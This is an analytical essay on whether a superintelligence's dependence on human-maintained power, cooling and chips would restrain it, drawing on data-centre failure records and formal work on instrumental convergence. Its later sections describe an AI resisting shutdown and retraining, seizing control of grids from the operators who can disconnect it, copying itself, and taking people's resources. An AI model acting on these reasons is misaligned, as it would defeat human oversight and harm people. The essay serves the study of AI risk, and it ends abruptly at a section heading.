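# Does greater intelligence make an AI that depends on computer networks safer or more dangerous?

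## The two answers and the terms they use

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Like present AI systems, it would run on chips in data centres, which depend on power stations, cooling water, cables and the people who keep all of it working. Writers on AI risk disagree about what this dependence implies.

According to the dependence argument, greater intelligence makes an AI that depends on computer networks safer. An AI that needs people to keep its hardware running has a reason not to harm them, and the more intelligent it is, the better it will see that reason. According to the opposite answer, the capability argument, greater intelligence only makes an AI better at pursuing whatever goals it has. If those goals take no account of people, a more intelligent AI can do more damage, and it can also find ways to do without the people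 who maintain it.

Both answers are about whether an AI becomes more or less dangerous as its intelligence increases. An AI could be dangerous at every level of intelligence and still become less dangerous as the level rises, or it could be harmless at every level so far and become more dangerous.

### Capability and goals

"Intelligence" here means capability, or how well a system can achieve goals across many situations, whatever those goals are. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of the field, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) observe that most accounts of superintelligence give no exact definition and only compare the machine with the cleverest humans. In one of the sharper definitions they report, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defines intelligence as the ability to reliably hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. For example, of the enormous number of ways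 to arrange a heap of atoms, hardly any make a working car, so an engineer who builds one has hit a tiny target, whether or not the car was worth having.

The "AGI" in the survey's title stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that performs at or above human level across a wide variety of domains, including new ones. A superintelligence would go well beyond that.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve a final goal. In the standard example, an AI whose final goal is to have as many paperclips as possible would also want wire, money and electricity, but only for the sake of paperclips. Here, a system "wants" something if it picks actions that tend to bring that thing about, whether or not it has feelings.

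Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to share some instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Sotala and Yampolskiy credit it to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Extra resources help with nearly any goal, and an agent that preserves itself is more likely to achieve its goals. Both sides of the dispute rely on this thesis. Defenders of the dependence argument stress that an AI must stay in operation, while defenders of the capability argument stress that it would gather resources and might take them from others.

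### Four outcomes

People who argue about whether AI is "dangerous" often have different outcomes in mind.

Extinction means that every human dies. Mass death means that very many people die but others survive. Sotala and Yampolskiy call a risk catastrophic if it could seriously damage human well-being on a global scale, which could include ten million or more deaths. They use "existential" only for risks that threaten extinction.

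Takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes, whether or not people survive. In takeover with people alive, people go on living, perhaps comfortably, but no longer decide what happens. This version matters most for the dependence argument. Limited harm is damage that stays local or that a society can repair. The survey gives examples from quite simple software: automated trading contributed to the 2010 stock market "flash crash", and automatic defence systems have malfunctioned and killed people.

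An argument can rule out one of these outcomes without ruling out the others. For example, the machines could take over without killing anyone.

### The dependence argument

In numbered form the argument runs as follows.

1. The AI runs on networks that only people can keep working.
2. The AI's goals require it to keep running.
3. Harming people would stop or degrade the networks.
4. The more intelligent the AI is, the more reliably it sees this and acts on it.

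So greater intelligence reduces the danger.

Premises 1 to 3 give the AI a reason not to harm people, but they do not establish that it will notice that reason or act on it. An AI of modest ability might wreck its own power supply by mistake. Premise 4 supplies the missing step, and it is the only premise that ties safety to intelligence. The argument does not require the AI to care about people, or to value its own survival for its own sake. Premise 2 requires only that survival be an instrumental goal, as instrumental convergence predicts.

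A recent and full statement of one answer is the essay *Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, a reply to the fears behind the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The essay grants that a machine far more intelligent than all of humanity could have the goal of maximizing paperclips, but argues that it would put survival first because it must survive to keep making them. The essay then asks the reader to imagine that the AI assigns its self-preservation to a subordinate program, which must map everything the AI cannot survive without. The program starts with the data centres, then adds the power and water systems, then the factories that make the fans, processors, memory chips, cables and server racks. The map goes on through the factories' suppliers and those suppliers' own suppliers, down to a cobalt mine in the Congo and the social network that guards it, and is never complete.

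The essay therefore concludes that the low-risk course for an AI is to keep people content, stop them from fighting wars that would destroy the chip industry, and change the world in small steps. An AI that cannot list all its dependencies cannot know which of them it would break by getting rid of people. Replacing the whole human support system with robots at once would risk everything on a plan that nobody can test in advance, and replacing it slowly would give people time to break things. The essay adds that an AI that cannot keep people happy has no reason to think a war against them would be easier.

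The essay states almost explicitly that a more intelligent system better understands its own limits and how much it depends on the world around it, which is Premise 4. It calls humility a "convergent instrumental goal", meaning one that almost any sufficiently intelligent agent would adopt as a means to its other goals.

### The capability argument

The opposing case rests on two claims.

1. Intelligence does not improve goals.
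2. Intelligence increases both the power to do harm and the power to end the dependence on people.

Claim 1 is usually stated as what Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, the view that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The thesis does not imply that an AI would be hostile, but Sotala and Yampolskiy write that a powerful AI could cause human extinction merely by being indifferent to human values, including human survival.

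For the first half of claim 2, the survey lists advantages an AI might have over people without being much more intelligent. It can copy itself, so its numbers can grow very fast. The copies, being similar in design, might coordinate better than human groups. A system that merely thought twice as fast as any person would beat people at any intellectual task with a time limit.

Another, older idea is that greater capability may lead to still greater capability. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could then build a still better one, and so on, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. Vinge thought Good had not addressed the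 most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not be humankind's tool.

The second half of claim 2 is the objection to the dependence argument. Self-sufficient AI means AI systems with enough machinery to maintain and copy themselves indefinitely if every human died. Building that machinery is an engineering problem, and greater capability includes being better at engineering.

*Why AI Won't Kill Us All* agrees with the opposing side that an intelligent machine could have nearly any final goal, and both sides expect the machine to try to keep running. They disagree about whether greater intelligence would make an AI that still needs people take better care of them or stop needing them sooner.

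### From Butler to the present

The dependence argument is older than the computer. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a playful letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, Samuel Butler (1863) described machines as a new kingdom of life that people were breeding to succeed them. He expected the machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to help them reproduce, to feed and repair them, and to recycle their remains into new machines. He asked readers to imagine Great Britain with every animal but man dead and all foreign contact cut off. The loss of human life would be terrible, he argued, and machines without mankind would be as badly off or worse.

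Butler also limited the argument, though not consistently. At one point he writes that the reproduction of machines will always remain in human hands, but a few lines later he says the dependence will last only until machines develop reproductive organs of their own. He thinks this may well happen, because people have an interest in bringing it about and machines already help to make machines. He also did not think dependence would make people fully safe. He expected machines to take over anyway, with people surviving under them as horses and dogs live under people, well treated and probably better off than before. His own advice was to destroy every machine immediately.

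In 2012, when Kaj Sotala was preparing the survey, Butler's letter was still one of only two sources he had for a category called "They Will Need Us". The category was for claims that AI poses no great risk because it will always need something that people have and will therefore preserve them. Sotala publicly asked for more sources. He excluded arguments based on trade because he wanted claims that an AI which destroyed humanity would lose something it could not replace.

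Few of the answers were substantial. Some people offered fiction, or the idea that machines can never be truly creative. One suggested that superintelligences would keep people to study, so as to understand their own origins and the kinds of aliens they might one day meet. The most substantial answer came second-hand from an interviewer, who reported from notes that Vernor Vinge, the novelist and mathematician who wrote *Technological Singularity*, had given two reasons why machines might keep people. The first was that life resembles a program whose routines call on one another in so many places that it is very hard to remove every dependency. The second was that people could serve as a kind of backup system, because if all the machines disappeared, people would by their nature build their way up to superintelligence again. The remark about dependencies anticipates the endless map in *Why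 AI Won't Kill Us All*. The backup argument is different because it gives machines a reason to keep people even if people do none of the daily upkeep.

The published survey has no separate heading for this category, although it was meant to be broad. When Sotala, Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser announced their draft of *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, they said they were trying to cover all the major proposals made so far. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which issued the work as a technical report, counted 60 pages and more than 250 references. The category would have fit most naturally under "Do nothing", where the survey reviews the reasons for taking no action, which are that AGI is too distant, that it carries little risk, and that human extinction would not matter. The most similar view is that of the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, who expects superintelligence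 to arise from systems that join up the intelligence of everyone on Earth, so that people would be parts of it.

When Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss an AI's need for people, they treat it as a limit on speed. An AI that needs humans to make better hardware can improve that hardware only as fast as the humans work, but they add that automated manufacturing may already have removed this limit by the time AGI arrives. They also describe the reverse dependence, in which people hand over so much work to AI systems that they can no longer manage without them.

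By 2023 a new version of the argument, based on instrumental convergence, was circulating online. It held that AI systems have goals such as learning and growing, which they can pursue only if they exist. They need the electricity and other resources that people supply, so on this view an AI that exterminated people would also destroy itself. A superhuman AI would know that it depends on humans, who can live without AI. This version also assumed that there would be many AIs, and that the few bent on destruction would face all the others as well as humanity.

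When pressed by critics, the proponent of this version conceded that machines would one day manage without people, but expected robotics to take much longer to advance than software. This is the same limit as Butler's, 160 years later. To explain what would protect people after that day, the proponent made a separate argument, that empathy and compassion might grow along with intelligence.

### Two arguments that resemble it

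The idea that intelligence brings moral goodness is easy to confuse with the dependence argument, because both predict that a more intelligent AI will treat people better. On the moral view, an intelligent enough AI comes to have better final goals, whereas on the dependence view it spares people because it needs them, and its final goals may stay as they were. If the AI became self-sufficient, a morally good one would go on treating people well, but one restrained only by its dependence would lose that restraint. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention the claim that superior intelligence must lead to more moral behaviour, and note that some authors who build on related arguments still regard AGI risk as worth worrying about.

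The dependence argument also differs from the claim that trade with people benefits an AI. That claim rests on the principle of comparative advantage, by which two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 100 designs or repair 10 cables, while a technician can produce one design or repair one cable. By repairing one cable, the AI gives up 10 designs and the technician gives up only one. If the AI gives the technician five designs for each repair, both gain. In this example the AI could still repair the cables itself, whereas in the dependence argument it cannot, so the cables stay broken without the technician.

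*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* lists mutualism, the biological term for a relationship in which each group provides something of value to the other, as one way AGI and humanity might settle into a stable arrangement short of catastrophe. Mutual benefit gives each side a reason to cooperate, but it does not imply that either would perish without the other. Sotala and Yampolskiy object that the argument from trade assumes the AI lacks the will or the opportunity to eliminate its human partners and replace them with better ones. They cite the economist Gregory Clark's example of working horses in Britain, whose number fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million by 1924, after the internal combustion engine had taken over much of their work. Clark observes that there was always some wage at which the horses could have kept their jobs, but it became too low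 to pay for their feed.

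## What computer networks need from people

Premise 1 of the dependence argument is that only people can keep the AI's networks working. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, defends this premise for the present, arguing that an AI that killed everyone today would doom itself because people run the power plants, replace broken parts and make the chips. One reader commented that a power-seeking AI would obviously need people for more than zero days, and that the interesting question is how many.

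If people stopped working, most of the electricity supply would probably fail within days, but a good share of the chips would still work years later if they had power.

### Electricity and backup fuel

People at a fossil-fuel power station keep the fuel coming in, watch the control room and correct small faults before automatic protection trips the plant, disconnecting it from the grid. Nobody has tried leaving a whole national grid unattended, so the estimates are informal, and two of the clearest come from articles about zombies. National Geographic expects American fossil-fuel plants to trip within 24 hours if fuel stops arriving. According to The Straight Dope's *when the zombies take over how long till the electricity fails*, many coal plants would trip 12 to 18 hours after the control room emptied. Nuclear plants would probably last longer, since they commonly run for about 500 days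 between refuellings, but they supply only about a fifth of American electricity, and a reactor normally shuts down when the grid around it collapses.

A data centre that loses grid power runs on batteries for a few minutes and then on generators. Most operators use diesel generators, according to Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026). The institute's widely used standard for data centres requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site, Mission Critical reported. A site may store more, but in a long outage somebody eventually has to deliver fuel by tanker.

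Generators need maintenance as well as fuel. According to the manufacturer Cummins, the international standard limits a generator with a standby rating to 200 hours of running a year, a little over eight days. An engine can run past that limit, and manufacturers sell other classes of generator for continuous use, but any diesel engine needs fresh oil, new filters and occasional repairs. Without people, then, most data centres would probably shut down within days, and a well-stocked one perhaps within a couple of weeks.

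### Cooling

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which fans, pumps and chillers carry away. A chip that gets too hot slows down and then switches itself off, so a densely packed data center hall that lost cooling but kept power would stop working within minutes.

Cooling failures rarely interrupt computing while people look after the equipment. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, list 678 interruptions to a training job at Meta that ran on about 32,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing for AI. Cooling failures caused only two of them. Heat can also affect training speed, which varied by 1 to 2% with the midday temperature when Meta trained its Llama 3 model, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

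How long a cooling plant would run without people depends on its design. Technicians clean filters, treat water and replace worn pumps, and a plant that evaporates fresh water also needs a working water supply. A simpler design can run much longer without maintenance. In 2018 Microsoft sealed 864 servers and their cooling equipment in a steel tube and sank it off the Orkney Islands in Scotland, where the sea carried the heat away. The servers ran for two years with nobody able to reach them.

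### Failed servers and chips

Software already handles much of the work when machines break. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a routine for a fleet of thousands of GPUs in which automatic checks find a faulty server and stop sending it new jobs. The repair can be a software reboot, a power cycle or a handover to the manufacturer. The server goes back into use only after a test of at least two hours.

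During 54 days of Llama 3 training, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, only three of which needed significant manual intervention. Automation gets the job running again, often by removing the faulty server and continuing with others. But the cluster is then one server smaller until a technician repairs or replaces the faulty one.

Some faults also take expert work to find. In the newer Meta record, 37 interruptions came from numerical errors, including cases where a machine had silently computed wrong results. Engineers traced them to seven servers, and an investigation could take several days. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers two and a half years of errors on Delta, a system with 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois. It describes one memory fault that persisted for 17 days during a test period because there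 was no monitoring to prompt a reset.

The Llama 3 record allows an estimate of how fast a cluster would shrink without repair. Meta counted 419 interruptions on a cluster of 16,384 GPUs and attributed about 78% of them, or roughly 327, to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

327 ÷ 16,384 ≈ 0.020 failures per GPU in 54 days

0.020 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 0.135 failures per GPU per year

Suppose that each failure disables one GPU, failures come at a constant rate and nobody repairs anything. The share still working after *t* years is then e^(−0.135*t*). That leaves 87% of the cluster (about 14,300 GPUs) after one year, 67% (about 10,900) after three and 51% (about 8,300) after five.

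Counting all 419 interruptions would raise the rate to about 0.17 a year. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* gives a rate of one failure per GPU every 50,000 hours, which is so nearly the same that it may come from the same training run.

The assumed loss of one GPU per failure could be too low or too high. Meta's servers of this kind hold eight GPUs each, and operators usually take the whole server out of use. If every failure retired all eight, only about a third of the cluster would be left after a year. But an interruption often leaves the hardware undamaged. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such failures, cites two records of how often restarting on the same machines is enough. Restarting resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs.

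Newer records leave the hardware failure rate uncertain. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, again with 78% due to hardware. With eight GPUs to a server, that is about 0.08 hardware failures per GPU per year, well below the Llama 3 figure. But they also estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes, which implies a rate almost three times as high as their daily count. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 504 GPUs of a later generation, which had 17 failures in 55 days. That is about 0.22 per GPU per year, but 17 failures are too few to show whether newer chips fail more often.

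Records of hardware that had to be repaired or replaced are less encouraging. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, bases its hardware failure rate on the Titan supercomputer, whose 18,688 GPUs were in service for nearly seven years. The GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, which the model rounds to 0.3 failures a year, though replacements installed in 2017 were considerably more reliable. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM has had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month on its AI systems, and many of the failures required the manufacturer's help.

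| Record and assumption | Left after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, each hardware failure removes one GPU | 87% | 67% | 51% |
| Llama 3, each hardware failure removes a server of eight | 34% | 4% | under 1% |
| Llama 3, a restart clears 73% of all interruptions | 95% | 87% | 79% |
| Salpekar and colleagues' daily count, one GPU per hardware failure | 92% | 78% | 66% |
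| Titan, 0.3 failures per GPU per year | 74% | 41% | 22% |
| IBM, 2 to 5% a month | 54–78% | 16–48% | 5–30% |

The range is wide, but in nearly every row a usable part of the cluster survives for years. An AI would not need all of it. Training a large model usually requires every GPU to work at once, but the finished model can run on a small fraction of those machines. As the cluster shrank, the AI would run in fewer or slower copies long before it stopped running altogether.

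The servers on the seabed did better than any row of the table. Microsoft found that they failed at one-eighth of the rate on land. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center* reports that six of 855 servers failed, against eight of 135 in a parallel trial on land. At the seabed rate, about 98% would still be working after five years. The tube contained dry nitrogen, which corrodes parts less than oxygen does, and the researchers suspect that having nobody inside to bump into the equipment also helped. People who go in to fix servers therefore seem to break some of them too. These were cloud servers rather than the hot, densely packed GPU machines that run the largest models, so the failure rate may not carry over.

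### Why the power would go first

These percentages assume that the electricity stays on. At the Llama 3 failure rate, the cluster would lose about three of its 16,384 GPUs in 12 hours, which is how long a minimum store of generator fuel lasts, and about 50 in 200 hours. When the generators ran out of fuel, all the remaining GPUs would stop at once.

Shared systems already cause the biggest outages. Cui and colleagues count eight outages that took down all of Delta. Three came from network trouble, two from the file system, two from maintenance and one from a tornado that made the power fluctuate. None came from a GPU error, even though GPU errors made the average machine unavailable for about seven minutes a day.

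A power cut does not destroy the chips or erase a model from its disks, so in principle the AI could start again when the power came back. But people would have to restore the power. To restart a dead grid, grid operators and crews at the plants and substations must start a few plants without outside power and then reconnect the rest in a careful order.

The main exceptions are sites whose power supply needs little attention. The servers off Orkney drew on a local grid supplied entirely by wind, solar and experimental marine energy. A Microsoft researcher said they ran really well on a grid that most operators of data centres on land would consider unreliable. Ben Cutler, who led the project, was considering placing such a data centre beside an offshore wind farm. Such a site might outlast the national grid by months or years, but it would provide only a very small fraction of the computing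 that AI uses now.

### Cables and network equipment

Cables and switches connect the servers inside a data centre, and fibre-optic lines connect the data centre to others and to users. When a fibre line fails, an alarm alerts maintenance staff, who locate the fault and work with field technicians to repair the fibre or replace a failed module. *Toward Agentic Optical Networks* (2026) describes this manual routine as slow at large scale and vulnerable to staff turnover, and proposes using AI agents for more of the diagnosis.

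Links inside a data centre are quite reliable. At the Chinese company Alibaba, 0.057% of the links between servers and switches fail each month, and 0.051% of the switches that serve a rack have a critical error or crash, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). If nobody fixed them, about 3% of the links and 3% of the switches would be out of action after five years. A failed switch can cut off a whole rack, but the network inside the building would still fail more slowly than the GPUs in most of the records above.

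Engineers worry so much about network failures mostly because large clusters contain so many links. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each link lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first link failure in less than half an hour. The estimate is an illustration rather than a measurement, and the Alibaba rate implies that links last far longer than five years on average.

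Storms, diggers and ships' anchors can break the fibre outside a data centre, and a broken line stays broken until a crew repairs it. Losing a line would cut the data centre off from the rest of the network without stopping the machines inside. The damage would be greater for an AI whose parts are spread over several sites.

### Replacement chips

The end of chip production would have the slowest effect. AI Impacts puts the lifetime of a GPU at about five to seven years. Microsoft planned on a similar period for data centres that nobody enters, taking offline any servers that failed early and replacing the whole set after about five years.

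Spare parts would help for a while. Cui and colleagues calculate that operators need 5 to 20% more machines than a job requires to keep it running through GPU failures. A stock of spare GPUs one-fifth the size of the cluster would cover about a year and a half of losses at the Llama 3 rate, if someone were there to install them. With no spares and no new chips, about a quarter of the cluster would be left after ten years at that rate, and about 5% at Titan's rate, not counting the extra failures that come with age.

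Making new chips takes far more people than running old ones. AI Impacts notes that each step in the supply chain depends on a few key firms in different parts of the world, and that much of the necessary knowledge is in engineers' heads. The chips also need ores, chemicals, machine tools and transport, which have suppliers of their own. These dependencies would matter to an AI that meant to keep running for decades without people, though not in the first week.

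### How many people

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (June 2026), Ajeya Cotra guessed that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, and Timothy B. Lee answered "Yeah." Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Lee writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*.

This figure is only a guess, and Lee's agreement adds little independent evidence. Earlier in the conversation he had also suggested tens of millions, but for a society in which an AI makes all the high-level decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions. He then said he did not know whether the number was in the millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

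Very few of these people would work in data centres. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a design study for data centres in orbit, allows for about 400 maintenance operations per megawatt per year, which would take robots 560 to 700 hours. If technicians on the ground needed about as long, a very large site of one gigawatt would need only three or four hundred of them full time. This estimate rests on a planning figure for a data centre that does not exist and would be built quite differently from those on Earth, where racks need frequent cabling and other work by hand. But even if the true number were ten times higher, nearly all of Cotra's tens of millions would have to work elsewhere, in power, mining, manufacturing, transport and construction.

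Any count of the people AI needs also depends on whom it includes. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, remarked that it is very hard to separate the chips and energy that directly support AI from the rest of the economy. A technician needs food, a house and a road to work. The workforce could not keep going without the people who provide those, but including them moves the count towards the whole working population. Cotra's figure puts the people AI needs at around 1% of those alive, or fewer.

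Cotra calls for a detailed map of how many people, machines and power plants it takes to sustain an AI population of millions, which tasks people do and which robots do, and how many people could die today without affecting the AIs. She would then track the number over time. *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) is a partial substitute. It lists 21 technologies that an AI would need to maintain itself, including repair, spare parts, energy supply and protection from the weather. The list came largely from conversations with ChatGPT, and language models rated how hard each item would be to achieve. It gives an idea of what the map would have to cover, but it doesn't include a count of people.

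### Hands, experts and consent

When people say that AI "needs us", they may mean that it needs people in general, particular specialists, or people's willing cooperation. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

Computer networks need people in general to do physical work in particular places. Lee mentions miners, loggers and the workers who climb poles or move through crawl spaces to connect fibre. An AI could explain many of these tasks to a beginner through an earpiece. It could not easily gather the workers in one place, because a mine in Chile needs workers at the mine. Robots may come to do most of such a job but still leave a small part that needs a person on site. This need is very large today, and Cotra's estimate mainly describes it.

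Specialists are far fewer and much harder to replace. They include the operators who balance a grid, the engineers who know why one machine in a chip factory needs unusual settings, and the people who found the seven faulty servers at Meta. Without a few thousand key specialists, chip factories might stand idle even if billions of other people survived. This dependence would also weaken differently, because an AI that learned what the specialists know could manage by directing untrained workers.

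Willing cooperation is the hardest of the three to establish. None of the maintenance records above shows whether a repair would fail if the technician were threatened or didn't know who the work was for. Consent plausibly matters, since careless work on a cable or a pump is easy to do and hard to notice from a distance. AI Impacts accepts that an AI could enslave or perfectly persuade the people with the necessary skills until it had learned those skills itself. But it argues that this seems much harder than winning over a small, chosen group, because the AI would need the cooperation of all the relevant people across the world. The protection therefore depends on the number of people needed staying large.

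## Instrumental convergence as a reason to protect the networks and to control them

Premise 2 of the dependence argument is that the AI's goals require it to keep running. Instrumental convergence supports this premise and gives an AI a reason to protect the networks it runs on. It also gives the AI a reason to take control of them from humans, because the technicians and grid operators who keep a data centre running can also switch it off.

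### Why most goals require staying in operation

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that an AI with a harmless goal can still do harm. He described several "drives", tendencies that any sufficiently advanced AI will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short talk about the paper, is a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so any action that allows this scores very badly by its own standards, and it will try hard to prevent it. Omohundro also expected such a robot to break into other machines, copy itself, and seek space, time, matter and energy without particularly caring whom it hurt.

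In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named instrumental convergence and stated the idea more carefully. An instrumental goal is convergent if achieving it would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue such a goal.

Bostrom argues that an agent whose final goal extends some way into the future has a reason to stay in existence, even if it places no value on its own survival. If it still exists later, it can usually do something then to advance the goal. He claims only that such agents would care about survival to some degree, under a fairly wide range of conditions.

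An AI's goal similarly gives it a reason to keep that goal. If people retrained a paperclip-making AI to make staples, the world would end up with fewer paperclips, so the AI has a reason to resist the retraining. Bostrom considers keeping one's goals in one sense more basic than survival. Software can move to another machine or copy itself exactly, so losing one copy may hardly matter if another carries on with the same goal. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that an AI would want to spread its copies over distant places, so that losing any one of them would be less catastrophic.

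Premise 2 should therefore say that an AI's goal requires some system to keep pursuing it on some working network. An AI with copies on three continents would have much less reason to protect any single data centre, though all its copies might still need the same chip factories.

An AI's reason to keep its goals also creates a conflict with people that good maintenance does not remove. If people kept its chips, power and cooling in perfect order but planned to retrain it, the AI would still have a reason to resist them.

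One exception to the rule that agents keep their goals could help people. Bostrom notes that an agent might miss out on good deals if nobody trusts it, so it could have a reason to make keeping its promises a final goal and to let others verify the change. An AI that needed people might do this to win their cooperation, and it would still keep its promises after it stopped needing them. But this works only if people can check what an AI's final goals are.

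### What the same reasons imply about people

An AI whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi has no inherent reason to harm anyone. It needs electricity and chips, which people supply, so it has a reason to keep those people alive and working. But the same people could cut the power, replace the AI with a newer system or use the chips for something else. Bostrom argues that in many situations such an AI would have a reason to gather unlimited resources and, if possible, eliminate threats to itself and its goals.

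Bostrom accepts that people might make promoting human welfare the AI's best way to get digits. But if its situation changed so that destroying humanity promised more digits, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". He therefore warns against relying on instrumental values to make a superintelligence safe, and the dependence argument relies on them entirely.

Greater intelligence does not favour the reason to protect the networks over the reason to control them. According to Bostrom, a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its true instrumental reasons and act on them. This supports Premise 4, which holds that a more intelligent AI sees more reliably that it needs people. But such an AI will also see more reliably that the grid operators it needs can disconnect it.

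### When an indifferent agent takes a region's resources

Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments are informal. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) put them into a mathematical model and asked when an agent would leave alone a part of the world it does not care about.

The model divides the universe into regions, each with its own state. At every time step the agent chooses an action for each region. The resources it allocates to a region determine which actions it can take there, and each action may change the region's state, use up resources or produce new ones. The agent assigns a value to each region's final state and follows a plan that maximizes the total.

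An agent is indifferent to a region if it values all of the region's possible states equally. A plan for a region is a "cheap lunch" if each step gives back at least the resources that went into it and at least one step yields something new. The paper's example is solar panels, which take energy to make and later return that energy.

Let *u* be the best result the agent can get in all the other regions without additional resources. Suppose some plan for those regions would do better than *u*, and a cheap lunch in the indifferent region would supply everything the plan needs without using resources already committed elsewhere. Then every optimal strategy takes new resources from the indifferent region.

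A further theorem covers an agent that cares about the region a little. Let Δ be the difference in value between the region's best and worst states. The agent still takes resources if

value of the plan elsewhere > *u* + Δ

For example, suppose an AI could get 100 units of value in other regions without using resources from the region where people live, and 130 units with them. If the difference between the best and worst treatment of the region where people live is worth 10 units to the AI, it takes the resources, because 130 is more than 100 plus 10. If the difference is worth 40 units, the theorem no longer guarantees that it will take them.

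Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an AI would leave the Earth alone only if stripping it took more resources than it yielded, and they think it would easily yield more. They estimate that a square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day, and that the plants and other living matter on an average square metre hold about a hundred million joules of chemical energy. Richer supplies in space would not protect people, since an AI could use those as well as the Earth's.

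But the theorems guarantee only that the agent takes some action that yields new resources, which need not amount to "stripping". Buying electricity from a power company would count. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree that their agent would trade and cooperate with people as long as this brought it more than force would.

The case changes if the agent needs the region to keep running. Suppose an AI could melt down the copper in the power grid that runs its chips. The AI would then stop working and could not use the copper, so the plan would not meet the theorem's conditions. The model can represent this only crudely. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest representing the agent's death with a rule that permanently removes all its effective actions once certain regions enter certain states. They call such additions somewhat ad hoc because their model treats the agent as separate from the world around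 it.

A small change to their "Bit Universe" example shows what the rule would do. Each region in the example is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, permanently destroying it, to gain a unit of energy, and can spend a unit of energy to set a bit elsewhere to the value it wants. If it is indifferent to a region and has enough to do in the others, it burns all of that region's bits or all but one.

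Suppose, in an example not from the paper, that the region has 100 bits and the agent needs at least 30 of them to keep working. It would burn about 70 and leave 30. If it later found a way to run on five, it would burn about 25 more.

The AI's need for supplies therefore protects only the part of the human world that keeps it running, and only while the AI has no substitute. Within those limits, the protection does not depend on goodwill, since even an agent that places no value on the region leaves the 30 bits alone.

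### Power as a range of options

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) instead asked how many possible goals would make it best for an agent to keep its options open.

Turner and colleagues work with Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of choice over time. The agent is always in one of a finite number of states, and its actions move it between them. A reward function gives each state a number for how much the agent values being there. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an agent that follows an optimal policy earns the highest possible discounted total reward. Turner and colleagues use optimal policies to represent highly intelligent agents.

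They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a state *s*, let *V*(*s*) be the highest discounted total that an agent starting there could collect under a reward function *R*. The power of the state is then

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

where the average runs over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

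Suppose that each state's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state can never leave, so it gets that state's reward forever, and the state's power is 1/2, the average reward. An agent that can choose freely between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards.

The theorem compares two actions that lead into separate parts of the environment. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) gives a simplified statement. Suppose the futures open to the agent after action A include a copy of all those open to it after action B, with the states relabelled. Then, for any reward function, at least as many of the possible rearrangements of its rewards among the states favour A as favour B, whatever the discount rate.

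Turner and colleagues prove that, for most reward functions, an optimal agent avoids shutdown. Shutdown leaves only one possible future, while nearly any other choice leaves several, including one equivalent to shutdown. The theorem assumes that the agent acts optimally and cares only about which states it visits, and that the environment has finitely many states and the required symmetry. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that agents that look far ahead would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of everyone else.

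In this theorem, "most" can mean as little as half. A sequel by Turner and Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), found that more symmetry makes the tendency stronger. In one small environment, the guaranteed share of rearrangements that favour avoiding shutdown rose from a half to three-quarters. For the video game Pac-Man, the paper suggests that the character would do best to die at once under perhaps one reward function in a million.

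### A counting example

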